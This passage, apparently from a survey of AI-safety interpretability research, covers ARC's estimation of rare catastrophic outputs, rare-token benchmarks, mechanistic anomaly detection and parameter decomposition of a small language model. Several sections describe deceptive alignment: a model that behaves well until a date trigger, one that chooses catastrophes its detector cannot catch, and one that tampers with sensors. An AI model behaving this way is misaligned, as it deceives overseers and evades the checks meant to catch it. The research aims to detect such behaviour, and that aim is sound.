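ARC has also matched sampling on problems without layers. One is to estimate, given k random directions in space, the probability that another random direction lies within 90° of all of them. The presumption of independence gives 1/2ᵏ, but the right answer depends on how the k directions are arranged. The same calculation gives the probability that a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros.

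Each direction contributes a factor of 1 if the new direction is within 90° of it and 0 otherwise, so the product of the factors is 1 only if the new direction is within 90° of all of them. ARC's algorithm multiplies the factors one at a time. After each one, it replaces the running product with the low-degree polynomial that fits it best, and at the end it computes the polynomial's average exactly. ARC reports that the approach also works for estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula and the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s (a relative of the determinant that is much harder to compute). ARC doesn't have a solution for directions that a learning algorithm has chosen.

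### Trained networks

Training is the main obstacle for cumulant propagation too. In a wide random network, the high-order cumulants are small enough for the algorithm to drop, but training can produce weights that make some of them large. Wu and colleagues suggest separating trained weights into a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, and a remainder that can be treated as random.

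ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network was on one with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer stay random, and training adjusts only the weights out of it. Before its final activation function, the network's output is close to a high-degree polynomial in the inputs. ARC sorts that polynomial's coefficients by degree into tables, which serve as the advice π. It believes an explainer could build these tables during training. The cumulants of the output are then an infinite sum of products of the tables. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC needs a faster way to find the terms that matter, and in 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress.

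Real inputs add another difficulty, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of messages that people send to a chatbot. One option is to use samples only to fit a model of the inputs, and then reason mechanistically about the network. For example, if the inputs are known to follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, the mean can be estimated from samples and the rest calculated. ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

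Identifying structure in trained weights and passing it to an estimator as advice is among the oldest parts of the Alignment Research Center's agenda. The center's best guess is that the advice should be a compressed description of the network, perhaps a short program that would generate it. The center says that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find one it does understand would be "a huge red flag".

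## Which safety claims could be supported about rare failures

Suppose a language model behaves well on every input its developers try but would cause a disaster on one input in a trillion. No practical number of tests is likely to reveal this. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that checks, on every input, whether the year is 2032. The model does exactly what its developers want until it detects that 2032 has arrived, and then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles to fool the model, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit. Safety researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well only while it appears to be in training or under test.

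ARC, where Hilton works, wants to estimate the probability of such a failure from the model's internals, without having to find an input that causes it.

### A detector, a distribution and a probability

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out the scheme with an imaginary engineering assistant M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. D is a distribution of project descriptions. The quantity to estimate is

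P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

ARC counts a behaviour as catastrophic only if it must never happen even once. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not. Under this definition, a harmless model should almost never trigger the detector by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated. A deceptive model would trigger it whenever it mistook a test for a real opportunity, which even a model that is very good at telling them apart will sometimes do. The estimate of how often a model triggers the detector therefore only has to be precise enough to distinguish the two kinds of model.

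The detector could instead check every action while the assistant is in use. ARC assumes this would cost too much, and adds that blocking an action could itself be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe alternative. It plans to train the model until the estimated probability is acceptably small. In adversarial training, the usual remedy, a red team searches for inputs that cause harm and the model is then trained on them, so the team must find at least one. With a good estimator, the team would need only a process with some tiny chance of producing one. Hilton suggests that testers who can't write a convincing newspaper from 2032 could randomise the president's name and other details they are unsure of, because the resulting distribution may include a version that would convince the model.

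### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Suppose a study of the weights shows that a model fails only when three internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of failure is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one failure would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about 3 million are enough for a crude estimate, because each condition appears about once on average in a million samples. With 300 million samples, or 100 million per condition, each condition would appear about 100 times, and the typical error of the product would be about 17%. ARC's example has 20 conditions, each with a probability of 1/100, which gives 10⁻⁴⁰.

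The calculation is valid only if the conditions are independent. The model in Hilton's example might check the date on a newspaper, the president's name and the price of a phone. If it really is 2032, all three checks succeed together. If this happens for one input in a million, the true probability of failure is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Each further check of this kind would lower the estimate by another factor of a million without changing the true probability. An estimator therefore has to identify both the conditions and the reasons they might coincide.

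Standard interpretability tools may miss the conditions that cause rare failures. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from sampled activations, and the samples will probably include no catastrophic inputs. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a "lethality" feature. Such a feature could be very informative about the risk of catastrophe, but an autoencoder would be unlikely to learn it because it would be almost useless for describing the model's activations on ordinary inputs.

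Estimators that work through a network one layer at a time can also miss that two values have a common cause. Suppose a network's first layer computes h(x), a complicated yes-or-no function that is "yes" for half of all inputs, and passes on both x and the answer. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. They always agree, so the true average output is 1. But if h is too complicated for the estimator to relate the answers to x, it will treat them as independent coin flips and return 0.5.

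ARC considers this a fundamental flaw of the layer-by-layer approach and thinks an estimator has to model all the layers together. But if the estimator considers only combinations of activations that some input could produce, it can return a probability above zero only when a catastrophic input exists, and determining whether one exists may be infeasible. If it allows impossible combinations, its estimate can be badly wrong for a network that checks its own activations for consistency, because it will predict that checks fail when they always succeed. ARC's tentative answer is to keep only summary statistics, such as averages and covariances, even if no real distribution has exactly those values.

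### Rare words from small transformers

Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried several estimators on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's highest logit goes to one particular token, such as "tree". The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Spanish text fragments and pieces of Python code. The tokens at different positions were independent.

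For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimator could use only the equivalent of 65,536 model runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always return zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. Each hit counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one, so an input made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a hit. The simpler method adjusts each token's probability separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the target's logit. The other changes an input one token at a time in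 a guided random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter, such as two identical tokens at the end.

The main method based on internals, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records the activations just before the final matrix that produces the logits. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, where a lies along a single direction chosen for the target token. It treats the parts as independent and combines every a with every b, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD returns the share of these that would produce the target token. Sorting the a values lets it count those combinations without going through every pair.

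Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD clearly beat naive sampling, which Wu and Hilton represented by the best constant guess. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one, barely beat that guess. The importance sampler that walks one token at a time did better on larger models, and the simpler importance sampler did better on smaller ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

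This was a limited test of what internals can contribute, because QLD uses only the last layer, as Hilton points out, and the importance samplers also use the model's gradients. But the result shows that examining a model's internals doesn't automatically work better than a good search for inputs.

Wu and Hilton still want methods that don't search for bad inputs, because the search can be infeasible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a hash function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can in practice find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Such methods could also help with training. Lowering an importance sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is adversarial training. An estimate like QLD's doesn't correspond to any red-teaming method, so lowering it could remove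 failures that a red team would never find.

### Scoring the estimates

If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates. They used a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, and nobody would have those probabilities in real use.

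*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a family of penalties that stay finite when an estimate is zero. The importance samplers often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, so their estimates were zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

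Parulekar and Liu also introduced GA-AMLS, a method that breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It samples many artificial activations from a distribution fitted to real ones and scores each by how close the target's logit is to being the highest. It discards the lowest-scoring activations and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that puts one below the current threshold, and raises the threshold for the next round. If a tenth of the set survives each of seven rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁷.

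When overestimates and underestimates carried about the same penalty, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because its errors were mostly overestimates. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer QLD for that reason, although a method that overestimates everything would also raise false alarms about harmless models. Importance sampling's lead in the earlier experiments seems to have depended at least partly on the adjustment.

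The distribution GA-AMLS fits may be wrong in the rare region that matters, and the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu call its estimates diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. The benchmark is least reliable for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the estimate that the benchmark treats as its true probability has a typical error of about 48%.

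Both studies used models with at most four layers, unnatural random inputs and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton admit that a dangerous single token would be easy to filter out, and that the worrying behaviours involve long outputs or actions in the world. They suggest using another model to define such behaviours as formal events. For example, "M writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 outputs "yes" when given the code and asked whether it has bugs.

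Other researchers already estimate the risk of whole harmful answers by generating some. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, keeps the request fixed and estimates how often a model will give a harmful reply when its words are picked partly at random. As Parulekar and Liu describe the method, it changes the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then corrects for the change with importance sampling. This needs far fewer samples than running the unmodified model until it gives a harmful reply, but it doesn't address harmful replies caused by an input trigger that testers can't find.

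### Rare outputs of random networks

For networks with random weights, reasoning from the weights already estimates the probability of rare events much better than sampling does. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues tested their cumulant propagation algorithm on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 when a neuron's total input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3.

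For very rare events, ordinary sampling has a larger typical error than always guessing zero. With N samples and a small true probability p, sampling's typical error is about √(p/N), while guessing zero has an error of p, which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. The version of cumulant propagation in this test used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, so 1/N was about 1 in 5,700. For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, cumulant propagation's relative error was still under 30%. It continued to beat sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, or about 2 in 100 million.

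These results are much stronger than those for language models, but the problem is much easier. The inputs follow a known bell curve, and training has not given the weights any structure. A random network also has no trigger like the one in Hilton's example. The experiment shows that an estimator can measure a rare event without observing it, as ARC's scheme requires.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

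An estimate of the probability of catastrophe is of little use if the model can make a catastrophe look harmless. ARC illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Developers train it to keep the diamond visible on camera. The camera shows the diamond when it is in the vault, but could also show it after a thief has stolen it and tampered with the camera. Mechanistic anomaly detection would examine the computation behind each output to check whether a good result came about for the usual reason.

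Suppose the six-weight network that computes the gap between x and y has only been examined on inputs where x is larger than y, so every output has come from the first neuron. The input (0.2, 0.9) then gives an output of 0.7, which looks ordinary but comes from the second neuron. An anomaly detector should flag it, but 0.7 is correct, so the detector would also have to distinguish an unfamiliar but sound mechanism from a bad one.

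Nobody has defined "the usual reason" precisely enough to settle such cases. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), speaking only for himself, says nobody has stated the hope as a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He thinks a working method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But he can't say how it would work, and he doubts anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, though the idea is "mostly on the back burner" while they study why models get a low loss at all.

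ARC has also suggested estimating the probability of tampering directly. A skilled tamperer might get caught one time in a trillion, and a good estimator could detect that probability even if nobody had ever seen a sophisticated attempt. Developers could then train the system to lower the probability. This replaces the question about reasons with another rare-event estimate, but it works only if the available tampering detector has some chance of catching every kind of tampering.

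### Behaviour hidden in the weights

The cryptographic argument for following the training run implies that some hidden behaviour can't be found from the finished weights alone. Even without deliberate concealment, accurately computing the probability of a rare event can be infeasible. The Alignment Research Center imagines a model that acts catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies a certain logical formula. The formula is a long list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true", and the input has to satisfy all of them. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can even tell, for every such formula, whether a satisfying input exists.

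A rough estimate is still easy to make. Each clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a random input satisfies it with probability 7/8. Treating 100 clauses as independent gives (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. Accounting for the formula's structure can improve this estimate. If 20 of the clauses contain "x₁ is true", setting x₁ to true satisfies all 20, and allowing for this raises the estimate about sevenfold.

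ARC regards this kind of estimate as reasonable for a formula chosen at random, even though it may be wrong for the particular formula. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, the same estimate could be disastrously low. In that case, however, the training process must have contained information about how the formula was selected. An estimator that tracks the network through training could start by treating the network as random and update its estimate as new structure enters the weights. ARC gives the same reply to the cryptographic limit. The training run itself shows that an efficient process can access this information.

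The reply works only if someone can recognise the relevant structure when it appears, which ARC can't yet do for any non-trivial case. It also doesn't help much without the network's training record, so an outside auditor who receives only the weights would still face the full cryptographic limit.

### What each claim takes for granted

Even a perfect estimator would support claims only about the inputs and events that someone had specified, and stronger claims about safety require more assumptions.

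| Claim | What it needs besides a correct estimate |
| --- | --- |
| The model's top token is "tree" for about one in 10 million of these strings | A stated distribution of strings |
| The model triggers the detector on fewer than one in a trillion of these requests | A stated distribution and a detector written as a program |
| The model acts catastrophically on fewer than one in a trillion of these requests | The above, a definition of catastrophe, and a detector that matches it and that the model can't fool |
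| The model is this unlikely to act catastrophically in use | All of the above, and a distribution that represents real use |

So far, the experiments on language models support only claims of the first kind, and only as estimates. A compact proof guarantees a bound on accuracy, but this guarantee also applies only to a stated distribution.

The distribution is hard to choose because it has to include situations that nobody has thought of. Adding noise to the training inputs makes it wider, and a distribution over all possible inputs must include every trigger. But most of those inputs are gibberish, and a low failure rate on them may be weak evidence about real use. A deceptive model could also wait for something it can predict and the testers can't, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve. ARC hopes eventually to understand the likely inputs as well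 as the model does.

ARC doesn't know how to build the detector either. Its default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine each suggested action. The weaker system could take more time, question the stronger one about every part of the action, run its own experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand. It wouldn't have to catch every catastrophe, because if it had even a small chance of recognising each one, a deceptive model would still trigger it more often than a harmless model would. But if a deceptive model knows which catastrophic actions are certain to go undetected, it could choose only those, and its estimated risk would be zero.

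The detector could also raise too many false alarms. Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an image classifier misread it, and a detector might similarly flag certain harmless actions. If harmless models produced such actions more often than deceptive models made mistakes, the estimate couldn't separate harmless models from deceptive ones. ARC hopes mechanistic anomaly detection will make detectors more robust, but the scheme would then depend on the part of the agenda that nobody can yet state precisely. ARC has given detectors a low priority because it thinks the estimation methods are more likely to fail.

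## Splitting a language model's weights into separate mechanisms

ARC's estimators need advice about the structure in trained weights, and nobody yet knows how to write that advice for a real language model. Parameter decomposition also looks for structure in the weights. It splits them into parts that add up to the original weights, trying to choose parts that each implement one mechanism. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the largest case so far. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, ran the project.

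The parts are called parameter components, and they should meet four requirements:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- On any given input, the network needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

All this assumes that a network leaves some of its mechanisms unused on each input. If it used all of them every time, there would be nothing to separate. The third requirement is strict. If two components cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one does, the network still counts as needing both.

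### A matrix with two components

The six-weight network from the first section, which computes the gap between x and y, has a 2 × 2 matrix of weights into its two neurons. The first row is (1, −1) and the second is (−1, 1). It splits into two parts:

A: first row (1, −1), second row (0, 0)  
B: first row (0, 0), second row (−1, 1)

Each part has a read vector v and a write vector u, and its matrix is uvᵀ. Part A reads x − y and writes it to the first neuron, while part B reads y − x and writes it to the second. A matrix of the form uvᵀ has rank one, and a rank-one part of a single weight matrix is called a subcomponent.

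For the input (0.9, 0.2), A sends 0.7 to the first neuron and B sends −0.7 to the second, which replaces it with zero, so the output is 0.7. Multiplying B by any number between 0 and 1 doesn't change this, because the second neuron's input stays at or below zero. Multiplying A by 0.5 halves the output to 0.35. The network therefore needs only A on this input, and only B on (0.2, 0.9).

However, the whole matrix A + B also has rank one. It reads x − y and writes to both neurons with opposite signs, so a method that required only that each part have rank one could leave the two mechanisms together. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in language models, where some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs depending on whether the value they read was positive or negative. Counting how often each part is used doesn't help separate the mechanisms, because the total is the same either way. Over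 1,000 inputs, half of them with x larger, the combined matrix is used 1,000 times, and A and B are used 500 times each.

The researchers therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. For a subcomponent that the network needs on n inputs, the penalty is n·log₂(1 + n). The combined matrix has a penalty of about 9,967, while the separate parts total about 8,969, so training now favors splitting them. The logarithm is motivated by description length. An error in a frequently used subcomponent does damage more often, so describing that subcomponent takes more digits.

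### From attributions to an adversary

The method has gone through three versions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first, attribution-based decomposition. It used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output on a given input, then ran the network with only the k highest-scoring components and trained them to reproduce the original output.

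Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose true mechanisms they knew. The first compresses many input features into a narrower layer and then reconstructs them, so it should have one mechanism per feature. The second computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three with a small error.

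The method was hard to extend. Each component had as many values as the network had weights, so storing a thousand components took a thousand times as much memory as storing the network. The user had to guess k in advance, and a wrong guess spoiled the result. The method also relied on gradients, which often poorly predict the effect of removing a component entirely.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with all three problems in June 2025. They saved memory by using subcomponents, which span only one matrix and can be grouped later. They also replaced k and the gradient scores with a learned prediction. For every subcomponent and input, a small helper network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then weakens each subcomponent by a random amount:

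m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1  
new weight matrix = the sum of m·uvᵀ over all subcomponents

If g is 1, m is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. Training pushes every g down while requiring the weakened network to match the original, so a subcomponent can keep a low g only if weakening it does little harm. This version recovered the mechanisms in the three earlier toy networks and in two harder ones on which the attribution-based method had failed.

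Random ablations rarely find the most damaging combination, so the 2026 version adds an adversary, which is an optimiser that chooses the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible. It also adds the penalty on frequent use and a remainder for each matrix that makes the sum exact. Training keeps the remainder small and always treats it as removable.

The small network shows why the adversary is needed. Suppose a decomposition contains two copies of A, one marked as important for gaps above 0.5 and the other for smaller gaps. A third part, −A, is never marked as important and is included only so that the three parts sum to A. With only the important parts switched on, every answer is correct. But for (0.9, 0.2), an adversary can switch on the second copy, leave −A off and get 1.4 instead of 0.7. Without this test, a decomposition could have one component per training input, which would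 reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly without explaining how it works.

The test also lets us combine explanations. If one set of components explains the network's answer to one input and another set explains its answer to a second input, the two sets together should still give both answers.

### How much of the model the subcomponents capture

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices and left out the table that converts tokens to and from activations. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which training used about 10,000. On average, the model needs 205 of those 10,000, or about 2%, at each position in a text.

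The table gives the model's loss on new text for different versions of its weights. The last column shows how far through its original training the model reached the same loss.

| Weights | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important subcomponents only | 2.94 | 12% |

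The last row shows a large loss of performance, though it compares well with the first section's autoencoder test on GPT-4, where replacing one layer's activations reduced performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The comparison is only rough because the models are so different.

The adversary changed the model's predictions far more. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore severely disrupt the model's output.

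Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue against aiming for complete robustness. A network in superposition holds many circuits that are idle on a given input, and each adds a little noise. The noise normally cancels, but an adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, and the remaining noise would add up. Structureless error weakened the compact proofs in the same way. The researchers limit the problem by making the adversary use the same ablation on every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit the noise in any one text.

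They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations people would actually make, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology, and checking that those are safe. This is reasonable for someone who edits a model and tests the result, but it doesn't show that untried combinations are safe.

### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wide substitute for a model's MLP, trained to reproduce the MLP's outputs from its inputs with only a few latents active. Per-layer transcoders each replace one MLP, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained both kinds on the same language model and replaced all four of its MLPs at once. For a given number of active parts, subcomponents raised the loss less than transcoders did, under three ways of counting the parts.

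That comparison favoured subcomponents because they learn to match the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually learn to match one layer at a time. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the subcomponents' advantage disappeared, and the best transcoders did better than the subcomponents, but only under the conditions they had trained in. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders. A substitute can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier substitutes.

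| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A faithful copy of an MLP should do about equally well in both tests. The transcoders trained with earlier errors had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, which lowers the loss but misrepresents what each MLP does.

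Transcoders are also prone to feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several narrow ones. The number of active latents grew almost in proportion to the number available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000). They also found that 57% of per-layer latents in a small dictionary had several close matches in a large one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents. The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence against splitting than the stable count, because subcomponents from different runs don't generally match each other closely.

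### Attention without heads

Transcoders replace MLPs but not attention layers. Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, although a computation can be spread over several heads. A subcomponent of an attention matrix covers all the heads in its layer, so the method can identify such a computation as one unit.

After the split, a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. Each pair contributes the product of what the query subcomponent reads at the current token, what the key subcomponent reads at the earlier token, and how well their write vectors line up in that head. The second layer used 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 possible pairs.

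A single pair of subcomponents, both important on over 96% of tokens, makes several heads in this layer attend to the previous token. The usual method would label one of these heads a "previous-token head" because it puts about 60% of its attention there. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, and removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. The heads seem to pick up different information from the previous token, though the evidence for that is weak.

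A more specialised query subcomponent responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs. It matters mostly when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, because it works with two key subcomponents that respond to those words. Together, the three appear to detect phrases like "it is" and "there is", but they also link verbs to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### A pronoun and a bracket

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find the circuit responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set of them needed for this prediction.

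When the search switched everything else off, it found six subcomponents, which form two pathways. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the position of "lost", through attention in the last layer. The other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when an adversary chose how strongly to switch on the rest, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six can't suppress the pathways that favour other words.

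A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents. The adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443, so the circuit is incomplete. It is also harder to interpret than the six-part version, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all of it. They suspect that much earlier work on circuits has the same flaw as the six-part version, because it also tests circuits without an adversary.

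The six-part circuit for "The prince lost his crown" contains subcomponents that respond in both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess sentence through it, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model may default to a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

The second case is the mathematical expression "< u , v", after which the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The circuit has 158 subcomponents, and removing two of them from the full model lowers the probability to 0.046. The model then favours other closing symbols, so it still has the information that something is open but not which symbol opened it. Attention in the second and third layers carries this information forward from the opening bracket. The layers work partly in sequence, with information that arrives through the second layer helping the third layer attend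 to an opening bracket.

### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent's read and write vectors describe what it does, changing one of them should change the model's behavior in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but barely respond to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write vector of one of these subcomponents with a vector that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

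Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a common way to adjust a model by training a small addition to its weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA was as effective as the edit and had fewer side effects. With 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near emoticons but more in other text. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had unusually clean subcomponents. The edit is good evidence that this subcomponent does what they thought, but it does little to show that editing by hand is a practical alternative to training.

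### Where words return

The training procedure does not refer to any word or concept. After training, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the 10,000 most active subcomponents. For each one, it received up to 30 excerpts in which the subcomponent was important, along with statistics about the tokens involved, and returned a label of about eight words, such as "closing parentheses and brackets in code and math".

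The researchers also tested whether the excerpts that activate a subcomponent seem to belong together in meaning. In this intruder test, a language model has to pick out the one excerpt that doesn't activate the subcomponent, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than those trained on the final output. A high score doesn't show that a label for the subcomponent is right.

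Components that nobody can describe could meet all four requirements, because each requirement is a calculation on weights and outputs. A few may already have been found. One of the output subcomponents most closely aligned with a second-layer head is labeled "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern". Another belongs to the bracket circuit. It seems to switch on at an opening symbol and off at the matching closing one, but the researchers couldn't work out which symbols. Gemini labeled it "fires on names, citations, proper nouns and formatting tokens", which would suggest, implausibly, that names help the model close a bracket. The search kept this subcomponent on the same grounds as the ones with sensible labels.

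Most of the subcomponents that the researchers examined were much easier to describe. This may be partly because the penalties favour subcomponents with narrow uses, and the narrow categories in human text often have names. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to try the method on models of biological data, which would better test whether subcomponents can still be described when fewer words are available.

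Human judgement also influenced the criteria. The penalty on frequent use was added partly because a researcher noticed subcomponents with two unrelated meanings. The split into A and B shows that the penalty can be justified without referring to meanings, but people found the problem by reading examples.

### Whether there are true mechanisms to find

The researchers could check their results on the toy networks because the mechanisms were known. This check isn't available for a language model, and Bushnaq and colleagues admit that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in one at all.

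If the subcomponents correspond to the model's mechanisms, decompositions that start from different random values should find the same subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 before training. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81, but that figure compares only one vector per latent. The subcomponents scored about 0.5 when their read and write vectors were compared separately.

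They reply that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, much as many different weight settings can give the same loss. They regard consistency as desirable but less important than faithfulness. This position is coherent, but it limits what a decomposition can establish. "The model has a mechanism for closing brackets" would then describe only one of several valid ways to divide the model's computation.

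### Which description should be short

Braun and colleagues based the original requirements on the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the shortest complete description of the data. It is less clear what the description should cover when the goal is to explain a model. The current method shortens the description of the weights that the model uses on each input, but researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, which also depends on how subcomponents interact through the neurons' nonlinear functions. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a short description of the weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Similarly, the links in their circuits measure how strongly one subcomponent influences another but don't identify the function that connects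 them.

The choice of description also affects what counts as one mechanism. To group subcomponents into full components, the researchers minimise a cost. Each time the model uses a component, the cost rises by log₂ k, the number of bits needed to pick it out of k components, plus α times its rank, which stands for the effort of writing it out. Two equally common subcomponents should merge if

α < (c / (1 − c)) · (log₂ k) / 2

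where c is the probability that one is important when the other is. With k = 10,000 and c = 0.9, they merge if α is below about 60. With c = 0.5, the limit is about 6.6. If α is 20, the first pair counts as one mechanism and the second as two, whereas if α is 5, both pairs merge. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully, and they mostly worked with ungrouped subcomponents, which they found interpretable enough.

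### The cost of a decomposition

Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about twice as much computation as training the language model. This estimate excludes the adversary, which needs several extra runs of the model at every step. Several settings also need tuning for each new model.

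Bushnaq and colleagues expect better engineering and better adversaries to help, and they suggest decomposing a model only for the kind of text of interest. This could take much less compute, but it would leave out mechanisms that such text doesn't use. Even a full decomposition has a similar problem, because the method separates mechanisms by when the model needs them. Nothing in the method pushes it to isolate a mechanism that its sample of text never triggers, such as a check for whether the year is 2032.

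## Loss-landscape degeneracy and the stages of training

Many different settings of a network's weights can give the same loss. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides a mathematical measure of how much the weights can vary without raising the loss. This measure depends on how the network computes its output, so if it changes during training, the network may have learned a new way to compute something. A researcher can detect the change without knowing what the network has learned.

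### Weights with room to move

In the six-weight network that computes the gap between x and y, doubling both weights into the first neuron doubles its activation. Halving the weight out of that neuron cancels the change, so the output stays the same for every input. Any positive factor works in place of 2, and the second neuron can be rescaled the same way.

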